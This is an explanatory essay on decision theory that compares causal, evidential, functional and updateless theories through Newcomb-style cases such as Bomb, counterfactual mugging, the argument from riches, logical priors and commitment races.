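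This case has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, but the delay is longer and the sacrifice is greater. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay because her rescue depended on it needs either to accept the amputation too or to explain why it is different. Some people will find paying the driver less attractive as a result.

Some respondents said that the critic had won by definition, because part of the disagreement is whether rationality applies only to acts. A defender of CDT objected instead to how people compare the theories. In stories where followers of FDT do well, they can make themselves reliable just by deciding to follow FDT, while a follower of CDT is usually assumed to have no mental act that would bind her. If she could bind herself by deciding to follow FDT before the driver judged her, CDT would recommend doing so, and she would be rescued too. If she can't, telling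 her that she would be better off as a follower of FDT isn't much use.

### A theory of commitment

A proposal from July 2026 would keep the recommendations of updateless theories but drop the claim that following them is rational. It treats decision theory as the study of which acts are rational, and adds a separate "commitment theory" about how agents should get their later selves to act irrationally. It centers on a single, general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver while agreeing that she would be better off keeping her money. She needn't believe that her choice changes the past or affects some alternative reality.

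Whether anyone can make such a commitment is partly a psychological question. On this proposal, making one is like telling yourself at night to get up early, which sometimes works even if you don't feel like it in the morning. DiGiovanni objects that getting up early goes against our inclinations much less than leaving money in an open box does, let alone cutting off a leg.

The proposal also describes the commitment as good by definition, which isn't quite right. It is trivially good to commit now to whatever it would be good to commit to now, but it doesn't follow that you should commit now to whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Suppose that the predictor in counterfactual mugging tossed her coin this morning, and you learn at noon that it landed tails and that she will ask you for $100 this evening. Being committed to paying would have been worth $4,950 yesterday, but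 if you make the commitment at noon, you lose $100. The proposal's answer is that this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody was predicting them accurately enough before they made the commitment. That may well be true, but it is an empirical claim and could be false of an agent that is easier to copy or simulate.

Some supporters of updatelessness don't accept the compromise. They treat the question of what is rational as part of the question of what we should do, and they are reluctant to say that we should make ourselves irrational when there might be a simpler account on which we should always act rationally. Defenders of the compromise answer that rationality might have two parts, one for choosing and one for keeping commitments.

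It is also unclear what the commitment requires. One reader wondered whether making it had committed him to always demanding $9 when dividing $10 with someone else.

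## Does doing better show that a choice is rational?

In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box win $990,000 on average and people who take both win $11,000, as anyone can work out before choosing. If the point of choosing well is to get what you want, it seems odd to count the poorer group as the rational one. Philosophers name this argument after a question one-boxers have long used to taunt two-boxers, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to every case in which followers of FDT end up with more than their rivals. They think the argument from precommitment also gets its force from this one, since nobody would want to bind herself if it didn't get her more of what she wants.

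### Rewards for irrationality

Gibbard and Harper replied that if a predictor is good enough and pays people for being irrational, irrational people will be rich. Lewis gave the same answer in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), writing that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He argued that a two-boxer doesn't turn down a million, since there is usually no million available by the time she chooses.

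Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept this reply. They would have to if a predictor could reward irrationality under any theory of rationality. He imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to choose irrationally according to EDT. If the irrational choice is taking one box, then taking one box is excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it after all. The same is true of taking both. If EDT ranks the two equally, the predictor never leaves a million, so taking both is worth $1,000 more and they aren't equal. The story is contradictory in every case. An evidential decision theorist can therefore consistently deny that anyone gets rich by being irrational, unless the reward is a surprise. Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff.

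Meacham finds the standard reply unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent, since a causal decision theorist will regard the acts she recommends as rational. It also gives an evidential decision theorist no reason to change her mind, because she thinks that if a predictor reliably rewards an act in advance, the act is rational. A better reply would undermine the idea that riches are a sign of rationality. Causal decision theorists have tried to do this by looking for cases in which EDT makes people poor.

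In the transparent Newcomb problem, followers of EDT take both boxes and usually find only $1,000. In a problem that Frank Arntzenius published in 2008, they do worse than followers of CDT. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. A causal decision theorist ignores the prediction, because it has no bearing on what her bet can cause, and backs the Yankees every time. She can expect nine wins and one loss, for a net profit of $7. An evidential decision theorist backs the Red Sox every time, because she would rather win $2 than $1 if she hears that she will win, and would rather lose $1 than $2 if she hears that she will lose. She can expect one win and nine losses, for a net loss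 of $7.

Meacham says we could conclude from such cases either that riches are irrelevant to whether a choice is rational or that both standard theories are flawed. An updateless theorist will prefer the second conclusion. She leaves the $1,000 behind when she sees two full boxes, and she backs the Yankees because that policy is worth $7 by her prior. Given these cases, an evidential decision theorist can't use the argument from riches against CDT, but an updateless theorist can still use it against both CDT and EDT.

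### Equal opportunities

A more promising reply for causal decision theorists is that the two groups never had the same opportunities. *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (Wells 2019) treats the argument from riches as an inference to the best explanation, on which one-boxers are richer supposedly because they are rational. Wells compares Newcomb's problem with "Bluecomb", in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both, one-boxers will be much richer. But they are rich because of their eyes, and each of them could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor uses a brain scan, one-boxers are rich because they tend to have whatever property the scan detects.

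Yudkowsky and Soares would say that eye color is like the smoking lesion and unlike a predictor. Someone with green eyes gains nothing by becoming a one-boxer, but in Newcomb's problem she only has to take one box predictably to gain. Wells can reply that someone who lacked the neural property and took one box anyway would find the box empty. Which comparison is right depends on whether we should hold the scan's result fixed when we suppose that she chose differently, and the two sides already disagreed about that.

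Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the dispute as a conversation between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The two-boxer suggests comparing what each choice would earn from the same long series of boxes. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the averages are

| | From the boxes a one-boxer faces | From the boxes a two-boxer faces |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
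| Take both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

The one-boxer compares her own $990,000 with the two-boxer's $11,000. The two-boxer compares the figures within each column, where taking both boxes is always $1,000 better. The two-boxer therefore judges rationality by how much wealth a person creates from her opportunities, not by how much she has at the end.

Wells also describes a case in which everyone has the same opportunities and EDT still does worse. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Taking it for free is better, and is worth $1,000 on average. A predictor has forecast whether the agent will pay, and has set a light according to both the forecast and the contents. The light is always on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast was that the agent would take it for free. It is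 always off if the box holds the invoice and the forecast was that the agent would pay. Otherwise, another coin toss decides.

Suppose the predictor is infallible and the agent sees that the light is on. Paying for the box would then show that it contains the cheque, so she would be sure to gain $3,000. Taking it for free would leave a one-in-three chance of the invoice, and she would gain about $2,667 on average. If the light is off, paying loses about $3,667 on average and taking the box for free loses $4,000. An evidential decision theorist who looks at the light will therefore pay for the box either way. She can foresee this, so she pays $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000. An updateless agent does the same, because her policy can't affect the coin.

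Arif Ahmed objects that the two agents aren't in the same position at the start, because they expect different things of themselves later. Weatherson replies that this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where one agent expects a full box and the other an empty one. His own example, a guessing game against a predictor, avoids the objection. Followers of one version of CDT average 127 units of utility in that game, and followers of EDT average 42. But if he lowers a single payoff enough, followers of EDT earn more, even though each theory's recommendations stay the same. He concludes that followers of EDT can't coherently use the argument from riches. Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, also denies that the argument settles whether CDT is adequate.

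### Fair problems

No decision theory does best in every possible situation. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who doesn't follow FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor cares only whether the agent will take one box, not how or why. They report that they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

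*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* uses a symmetry argument to defend setting the other problems aside. For every benefactor who fills a box only for followers of CDT, we can imagine another who fills it only for followers of FDT. If we gave equal weight to every imaginable problem, we would have no reason to prefer any theory to another, even when one is obviously bad.

It is hard to say exactly which problems are fair. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example that causes trouble for their own definition. Someone has a copy of an agent who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who does the same thing as the copy. The punishment depends only on what people do, so the problem seems fair. But the agent herself will always lose, while followers of other theories may not. Intuitively, we should compare her with a causal decision theorist who has to act differently from a copy of himself, but Yudkowsky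 and Soares don't know a general way to translate a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz raises a more basic difficulty by asking what it means for an outcome to "depend" only on the agent's behaviour. If it means that her behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do best. If it refers to what would happen if she acted differently, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a third reading on which followers of FDT do better in the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

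Abram Demski, commenting on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, suggests avoiding the need to define fairness by considering only single-player games. The rules of such a game list the chance events, the points at which the player moves and what she knows at each point. The rules can't refer to her decision theory, so they can't reward or punish her for it. In this setting, the policy with the highest expected utility by the prior is well defined, and an updateless agent follows it. Demski acknowledges that this leaves out games with several players and uncertainty about logic. A causal decision theorist can also object that if the game treats a predictor's forecast as another point at which the player herself moves, it already assumes that her choice settles the forecast.

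### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, turns the argument from riches around. In "Newcomb's Revenge", the agent again chooses between an opaque box and both boxes, and the transparent one again contains $1,000. But this time, the predictor has tried to find out what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she concluded that the agent would take both boxes there, and nothing if she concluded that the agent would take one. Schwarz assumes that everyone who faces Newcomb's Revenge takes both boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the average winnings are

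| What the agent would do in Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $991,000 |

Someone who will face exactly one of these problems should want to be a one-boxer only if she thinks it has more than about a 50.03% chance of being Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares would call the new problem unfair. They acknowledge that one can always punish people in one problem for behaving rationally in another, but they don't think such cases count against a theory. Schwarz replies that the new problem is analogous to Newcomb's problem, since in both the predictor favours people with a certain disposition. In Newcomb's problem, however, the disposition concerns the choice the agent is making now, so she can get the million by being someone who predictably makes that choice. This difference helps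 one-boxers only if her choice now bears on a forecast made yesterday, which causal decision theorists deny.

One of Schwarz's readers argued that situations like Newcomb's problem are much more common, because people often decide whether to trust us by judging our characters, and few reward us for being untrustworthy. Schwarz answered that this may be true if people care only about things like money or time in prison, but that real people also care about integrity, their reputations and each other. Once their utilities include these, the situations may no longer resemble Newcomb's problem.

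If the reader is right, one-boxers do better because of which predictors happen to exist. An updateless agent can take this into account, because her policy covers both Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge. She has no general commitment to taking one box, and would take both boxes in each problem if her prior made Newcomb's Revenge the more likely of the two.

### Blackmail and Procreation

In his review, Schwarz says that whether followers of FDT do better depends on how we measure success. Suppose a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people demands $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin you. You will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. Among people who receive the demand, followers of CDT pay $1 and followers of FDT are ruined. If we also count how often people receive such demands,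 followers of FDT may do better, because the blackmailer usually leaves them alone.

A reader objected that FDT recommends paying if the blackmailer is unreliable enough. Schwarz agreed that the error rate matters, but his example works as long as there is some error rate at which FDT recommends refusing.

Schwarz accepts that it can make sense to count both effects, as an engineer would when designing an agent to do well over its whole life. But he thinks FDT goes further, because it also takes into account what other people who follow FDT would have done. In his case "Procreation", you are deciding whether to have children. You know that having them would make you miserable, but you would much rather live miserably than never have existed. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you would probably not exist,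 so he argues that it recommends having them. A causal decision theorist treats her own existence as settled, has no children and avoids the misery.

Some readers thought the story was impossible. If your father also had children only because his own existence depended on the choice, then the same must have been true of his father, and so on back. Someone at the start of the line would have had no such reason and would have remained childless. Another reader concluded that your father's choice must have differed from yours, and that the two therefore wouldn't depend on each other. Schwarz replied that he had said only that you have reason to believe your father faced the same choice, not that he definitely did. This makes the story possible, but it doesn't show that FDT must treat the two choices as linked. It is hard to say who is right without a full account of what would be different if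 FDT recommended something else.

Another objection is that the comparison is unfair because the two agents face different options. For a causal decision theorist, being childless means a good life, while for a follower of FDT it means never having lived. But two-boxers make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem when they point out that one-boxers had more money in front of them. Someone who uses this objection to defend FDT can't easily dismiss it when causal decision theorists use it.

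Schwarz also suggests that we could make agents resist blackmail and cooperate with each other by changing what they want. A causal decision theorist with enough pride would rather ruin both herself and the blackmailer than pay. One who cares about her twin as much as herself will cooperate with him. Either agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such cases practically never arise. A reader objected that this blurs the line between an agent's goals and her strategy for achieving them. If we may change her goals whenever a theory does badly, we can no longer learn much about the theory from her success.

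### Bomb

The argument from riches seems strongest when the predictor is nearly always right, because followers of an updateless theory then nearly always get the reward. Weatherson suspects that such theories go wrong in the rare cases where the agent knows that a reliable predictor has made a mistake. MacAskill's "Bomb" is an example of such a case.

An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free but contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will slowly burn to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. The predictor put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life and is the last person in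 the universe, so nobody will ever predict her choices again.

Let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death, and suppose that the predictor's forecast depends on what the agent would do in exactly this situation. By the prior, the expected losses are

Take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D

Take Right: $100

Left is the better policy unless D is more than 10²⁶ dollars, which is nearly a trillion times what the whole world produces in a year. If an agent holds that burning to death is worse than losing any sum of money, the prior favours Right. But then she should also pay $100 to avoid any other one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of such a death, and people accept much larger risks whenever they cross a road.

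Once the agent has seen the bomb, she is certain that she will lose D if she takes Left and $100 if she takes Right. Her choice is no longer evidence about whether there is a bomb, and it can't make the bomb disappear. CDT and EDT therefore recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because if her decision procedure had returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done so too, and Left would have been empty.

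MacAskill thinks that this is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and what each act will give her should choose the act with the highest utility. He doesn't think it matters that a careful reasoner is rarely certain of anything, because we could treat her evidence as certain or restate the principle for someone who is very nearly certain.

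Several readers pointed out that the principle also forbids the hitchhiker from paying the driver once she is safely in the city, and forbids leaving $1,000 behind when both boxes are visibly full. Anyone who already accepts those acts has rejected the principle, so stating it gives her no new reason to change her mind. But taking Left in Bomb is harder to accept than paying the driver. The hitchhiker is alive because she is someone who pays. Being someone who takes Left should have kept the bomb out of the box, but it didn't for the agent in Bomb, and she is about to die without having gained anything from it. The person who pays in counterfactual mugging also gains nothing from her disposition, but the Bomb agent's situation was much less likely and her loss is much worse.

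Another reader thought the case exploits our inability to think clearly about tiny chances of horrible outcomes, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. The agent then chooses between certainly losing $1,000 and certainly losing $100, and FDT still recommends losing $1,000. This recommendation sounds less insane, but it violates Guaranteed Payoffs in the same way.

### How the agent came to face the bomb

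Demski defends taking Left on the grounds that a decision problem must include how agents come to be in it. MacAskill's description includes a predictor and an error rate, so Demski thinks we should evaluate each policy using those odds. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who would take Left does better than someone who would take Right. Demski compares an agent who objects that she can see the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet at those odds and then complains that it no longer looks like a good one. Another commenter compared MacAskill's criticism to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

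These comparisons leave out the fact that the agent can still save her life for $100, whereas the gambler has already lost and the passengers can't get off the plane. A causal decision theorist can agree that it was sensible to place the bet or board the plane and still say that the agent should take Right.

Demski concedes that he is changing the problem, since MacAskill describes it from the standpoint of someone who has already seen the bomb. If MacAskill had said only that one box contained a bomb and the other cost $100, without mentioning a predictor, Demski's reason for taking Left would no longer apply. Followers of CDT and EDT would treat that as the same decision problem. Demski doesn't deny that an agent who follows his advice in front of a real bomb will burn to death, but he argues that this almost never happens.

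### What the simulated agent sees

The predictor ran a simulation of the agent, but Wei Dai noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb.

Suppose the simulated agent saw an empty box on the left. She would take it, as anyone would, so the predictor would almost certainly leave the bomb out. If the real agent sees a bomb, the predictor has made an extremely rare mistake. What the agent does on seeing a bomb did not affect the forecast, so UDT recommends Right, as do CDT and EDT. Now suppose the simulated agent saw a bomb. The forecast then depends on what the agent would do on seeing one, so UDT recommends Left.

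Dai concedes that this second version is a problem for UDT as a theory of how people should choose. A person may care about herself but not about a simulation of her, however similar. She will then want to take Right, since Left can only hurt her if she is the real agent and can't benefit her if she isn't. UDT can't represent this preference, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Dai thinks UDT is still suitable for an AI, which needn't have such selfish preferences. When a reader said that even a selfish person would have committed to Left before opening her eyes, Dai agreed, but added that she could point out that she had made no such commitment. He wasn't sure how to answer her.

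The August 2025 post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* goes further and denies that the agent knows she will burn. It argues that she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation, and that if she is the simulation, taking Left will save her $100 later. The post compares her to someone who wakes up in one of two identical rooms, depending on a fair coin toss. She can take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking it is worth $4,950 on average. Asking her what she should do given that the coin landed tails would be no use, because she can't know that it did.

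The post concedes that this argument for taking Left would not apply to an agent who could tell that she was real, because she would no longer be in the same position as the simulation. The argument also depends on how the predictor works. One reader imagined a predictor who carefully analysed the agent's brain instead of simulating her. FDT still seems to recommend Left in that case, but the agent has no particular reason to suspect that she is a simulation. The June 2026 critic of FDT makes a similar point by stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent can be sure that she isn't the simulation.

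Other readers of the August 2025 post objected to the note, because an agent could decide to do the opposite of whatever a note predicted, and the predictor would then be wrong every time she left a truthful one. A predictor with such a low error rate can't leave truthful notes for everyone. If she leaves notes extremely rarely and doesn't account for them in her forecast, the best policy by the prior is to take Left when there is no note and Right when a trustworthy note reports a bomb. The readers who said that FDT needn't recommend burning to death were right about this version.

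MacAskill's critics have found real gaps in his description, but they are easy to fill. Suppose the predictor put the bomb in Left only if she expected the agent to take Right on seeing the bomb and reading the note. The case is then consistent, because she doesn't have to show the note to everyone. Taking Left is still the best policy according to the prior unless D is above 10²⁶ dollars, so someone who accepts updatelessness without exceptions must say that the agent should take Left.

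### What "the most utility" means

MacAskill agrees with the spirit of judging theories by how much utility they get, but he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mean several things by this. Sometimes they compare how much utility followers of each theory get over time, and sometimes how much those followers would get on average if they faced the same problem repeatedly. Elsewhere they refer to expected utility without saying when the agent should calculate it. They even recommend acts that lead to low utility in the agent's actual situation because the same acts do well in situations she isn't in. Which theory does better in Bomb depends on which of these measures we use.

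| | Average loss for everyone the predictor assesses | Loss for an agent who sees the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Would take Left | 10⁻²⁴ × D | D |
| Would take Right | $100 | $100 |

Both sides can accept every figure in this table, so the figures alone can't settle which act is rational.

If the claim is about which theory an agent should live by, MacAskill's global CDT can accommodate it while still recommending Right in Bomb. Average results also don't always favour FDT. The June 2026 critic points out that in the smoking lesion case, non-smokers are healthier on average than smokers, although FDT recommends smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that refraining doesn't make anyone healthier. But two-boxers likewise say that one-boxing doesn't make anyone richer, so Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason other than average wealth to treat the two cases differently.

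Demski answers that "gets the most utility" should mean getting the highest expected utility according to the prior. MacAskill objects with an example. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then you tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He argues that if you should maximise expected utility according to your prior, you should choose avocado, which is absurd.

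Demski's reply to this is convincing. An updateless agent uses its prior to rank policies, and choosing whichever filling it turns out to like ranks above choosing avocado regardless. The agent therefore chooses hummus, just as the updateless walker takes her umbrella only when rain is forecast.

This makes the claim precise, but it won't persuade someone who rejects the prior as the standard. She can agree that taking Left has the highest expected utility by the prior, since that is arithmetic, but she thinks that what matters now is the expected utility of each act given everything the agent has learned, including that there is a bomb in the box. Schwarz proposes comparing theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. By this test, selfish followers of CDT generally do better than selfish followers of FDT. He admits that he can't prove this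 test is the right one, and Demski can't prove that the prior is the right standard.

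## Which prior to use, and when to commit

Someone who thinks an agent should choose policies by her prior still has to decide which prior. A person's beliefs change, and each set of beliefs is a prior relative to whatever she learns next. An updateless agent might use the beliefs she held just before the problem arose, those she held at the start of her life, or an idealised prior, meaning the probabilities a perfectly reasonable agent would have with no evidence.

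### Comparing the candidates

These priors can lead to different choices. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor asks for $100 on tails and would have paid $10,000 on heads. Suppose the predictor uses the toss from last year's cup final, which the agent saw land tails. Paying is worth −$100 by the beliefs the agent held this morning, but $4,950 by the beliefs the agent held as a child.

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) includes a case that separates the idealised prior from the other two. A creator reads an artificial agent's code and runs it only if the agent will plant flowers. Suppose existing is worth 100 to the agent, and planting reduces that by 10. An agent that knows it exists only loses by planting. Under a prior that leaves its existence open, a policy of planting is worth 90 and a policy of not planting is worth 0.

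| Prior | Cup final toss | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs just before the problem | Refuse to pay | Don't plant |
| Beliefs at the start of life | Pay | Don't plant |
| Idealised prior that leaves existence open | Pay | Plant |

The agent's beliefs just before the problem are the easiest to identify, but using them makes her choice depend on when she happened to learn the result of the match. If she had missed the match and heard the result from the predictor, she would pay.

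The start of life is a less arbitrary cut-off, but beliefs at that point are likely to be poor. For example, No-mega gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse a counterfactual mugger. An agent who began life thinking she was as likely to meet No-mega as to meet the mugger would refuse muggers all her life, even after it became obvious that No-mega didn't exist.

An idealised prior could give No-mega a suitably tiny probability, but there is no agreed method for finding such a prior. One could spread probability evenly over the possibilities or favour simpler hypotheses. These rules can conflict, and the first also depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

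Using an idealised prior also weakens the argument from commitment, because nobody ever held that prior and so no earlier self could have wanted to commit on the basis of it. DiGiovanni raises this objection to updateless arguments about self-locating belief, and to any policy that depends on not yet knowing whether one exists, since no agent was ever in that position.

An updateless theorist can reply that the prior expresses how much the agent cares about different possible worlds, rather than anyone's past beliefs. On this view, the prior doesn't have to come from an earlier self, but an agent who cares only about the world she is in has no reason to pay the mugger or plant the flowers.

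### A digit of pi

The choice of prior becomes harder when the uncertainty is mathematical. Suppose the predictor uses the 10,000th decimal digit of pi in place of a coin. If the digit is even, she asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, she pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had it been even. She picked the position before working out the digit, so she didn't choose it to favor herself. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit thinks odd and even equally likely, and under that prior a policy of paying is worth $4,950. But before answering, the agent calculates that the digit is 8.

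*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying. Imagine a program that can't yet calculate the digit and has to write a second program, which will be able to calculate it and will then face the predictor. The first program keeps any winnings and covers any loss. Its only decision is whether the second program should pay, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. It will accept if it is willing to bet on digits of pi at all. An agent who would write a program that pays, but would refuse to pay after doing the same calculation herself, is dynamically inconsistent in the same way as an agent who updates on a coin toss.

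But once she has calculated that the digit is even, she knows it could not have been odd, just as 2 + 2 could not have been anything but 4. Paying the predictor $100 would be a sacrifice for the sake of a world that could not have existed. The coin case is different because a coin that landed tails could have landed heads, and the agent can describe a consistent history in which it did.

She also can't set aside all of mathematics. When she sets aside a coin toss, she can still use all the arithmetic she knows to compare policies. With the digit, she must set aside one mathematical fact while using others to work out that paying is worth $4,950. She can't use ordinary probability theory to decide which facts to set aside, because it gives probability 1 to everything that follows from her axioms, including that the digit is 8.

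"Logical updatelessness" means choosing policies using probabilities that stay the same even when one proves something. It requires a "logical prior" that gives sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, including false ones. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an attempt to build something similar, in which each mathematical theory is scored by its chance of passing a randomly chosen consistency test. A consistent theory scores 1, and one with a well-hidden contradiction might score only slightly less. A statement gets the score of the highest-scoring theory that contains it, so "the digit is odd" could score quite highly even if the digit is even.

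The attempt ran into trouble with a second requirement, an account of what would happen if a false mathematical claim were true. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have needed to know what the agent would do on finding that it was even. She can learn this in the coin case by running a copy of the agent and telling it that the coin landed tails. But a copy told that the digit is even might calculate it, and a correct calculation would show that she had lied.

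She could tamper with the copy's calculation, but it is unclear how far the tampering should go. If 3 × 3 were 8, someone who multiplies digit by digit might conclude that 13 × 3 was 38, while someone who multiplies in binary might get a different answer. One reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested that the predictor compare the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, one can prove both "if it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent refuses", because anything follows from a falsehood. The predictor would believe the statement with the shorter proof. Another reader objected that if the digit itself had a very short proof, both statements would also have short proofs, and the agent might lose the $10,000 through no fault of her own.

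Demski offers a practical compromise. His agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and does what the policy prescribes for the results. The agent pays the predictor if the digit was too hard to calculate in the first stage, and otherwise refuses.

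The compromise leaves open how long the first stage should last. It must be long enough for the agent's beliefs to stop being chaotic before it chooses a policy, but short enough that the agent doesn't learn what it would have done better to ignore. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" and says it offers no principled way to set the length.

### Paying every week

Now suppose that the predictor comes back every week and always uses the same digit. If the digit had been odd, she would have paid $10,000 every week she predicted that the agent would pay. Under the original prior, paying has an expected value of $4,950 each time, so an updateless agent pays for as long as the predictor keeps asking, though many people who would pay once will feel foolish doing so by the hundredth week.

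After 100 weeks, the agent has lost $10,000. If the predictor had tossed a new coin each week, an agent who always paid would have gained about 50 × $10,000 − 50 × $100 = $495,000. When the predictor reuses one digit, 100 weeks of paying also has an expected value of $495,000 under the prior, since the agent has an even chance of gaining $1,000,000 or losing $10,000. Always paying therefore has the same expected value under the prior in both cases, even though it nearly always makes money with new coins and will never make money for this agent with the reused digit.

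One way to distinguish them is to have the agent always rank policies by the beliefs she held a year ago. She pays on each new coin, because a year ago she didn't know how it would land. She stops paying on the old digit once she has known it for a year, and eventually stops worrying about No-mega. But she would initially have wanted to bind herself to paying forever, so this approach is dynamically inconsistent. The choice of a year is also arbitrary.

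Defenders of pure updatelessness can answer that the agent keeps paying only because her prior gives her a reason to. This is persuasive if the prior is good. Philosophers discussing a single decision problem usually assume it is, because they take the agent's probabilities from the problem's description. A real agent has to find out what problem she faces, so she needs to start with a prior that takes many possibilities seriously and then dismiss most of them as she learns more. If she never updates, each of them can keep influencing her choices forever.

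### Moving the problem into the prior

Soto argues that this conflict between learning and commitment is unavoidable. An agent who lets her act depend on some fact can respond better to her circumstances, but someone who can predict her response may be able to exploit it. Ignoring the fact makes her harder to exploit, but she may then act on outdated beliefs. No general rule determines which facts should affect her acts. An updateless agent decides this by her prior, so her theory only moves the problem into the prior.

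Even if she learns everything before deciding what to use, others can still exploit that decision if it depends on what she has learned. If it doesn't, she is following a policy she could have chosen in advance.

In the discussion of Soto's post, Yudkowsky objected to the idea that an updateless agent would be afraid to learn. He wrote that, for an updateless agent, learning just means reacting to new information as her past self would have wanted, so information can't make her inconsistent with that past self.

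Soto agreed that an updateless agent can safely hear anything, and said his argument was about which information should affect what she does. Agents with different priors will disagree about which information that is, so their policies may clash. Yudkowsky's reply corrects a common misunderstanding of updatelessness, but it doesn't help an agent who has a bad prior or meets someone with a different one.

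### Threats and commitment races

A case from Schwarz shows both the appeal and the danger of committing early. A woman has found out about a man's indiscretion and is considering demanding hush money. If he refuses and exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret will come out too. Suppose the hush money is $10,000 and the scandal would cost each of them $100,000. Like the blackmailer with the computer program, she makes the demand only if she expects him to pay, so he saves $10,000 if he can convince her that he would refuse.

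But she can also commit first to making the demand, whatever response she expects from him. Refusing then no longer protects him, and he may decide that paying $10,000 is better than losing $100,000.

| | He refuses everyone | He pays only a blackmailer who has bound herself |
|---|---|---|
| She has bound herself to make the demand | Each loses $100,000 | He pays her $10,000 |
| She makes the demand only if she expects him to pay | No demand | No demand |

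If he resolves to refuse everyone and she finds out in time, she won't bind herself, and nothing happens. If she binds herself and he finds out in time, he pays. If each of them commits without knowing about the other's commitment, they end up in the top left cell, which is the worst outcome for both.

Both can reach that cell by following the policy that is best by their own priors. Suppose each assumes that whoever commits first will get their way. If he thinks there is a probability q that she has already bound herself, resolving to refuse costs him q × $100,000 on average, while letting her commit first costs him $10,000. He should therefore resolve to refuse if q is below 10%. By a similar calculation, she should bind herself if she puts the chance that he has already resolved to refuse below about 9%. If both put the chance at 5%, both commit and each loses $100,000.

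In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes this as a race that agents can get into if they care only about the consequences of their acts. An agent is ahead if she commits before she learns, or works out, what the other has committed to, regardless of who commits earlier in clock time. Thinking carefully about an opponent is therefore risky, because she may conclude that he has already committed and that her best response is to give in. So each agent has a reason to commit before thinking much, when they are most likely to choose badly. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two artificial agents each resolve to punish bullies, but they have adopted different standards of fair division. Each treats the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they go to war.

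Committing earlier helps against predictors that only react to what the agent is like. For example, an agent who rewrites herself before two brain scans does better than one who rewrites herself between them. But when the other party can also make commitments, an agent who commits earlier knows less about what they have done, and they have the same incentive to commit early.

Yudkowsky thinks that sensible agents can avoid races to commit first. Suppose two people have $10 to divide, and one demands $6, threatening to leave both with nothing if the other refuses. Yudkowsky, who considers $5 fair, would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is worth slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, so asking for half is better. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help, because his response depends only on its size.

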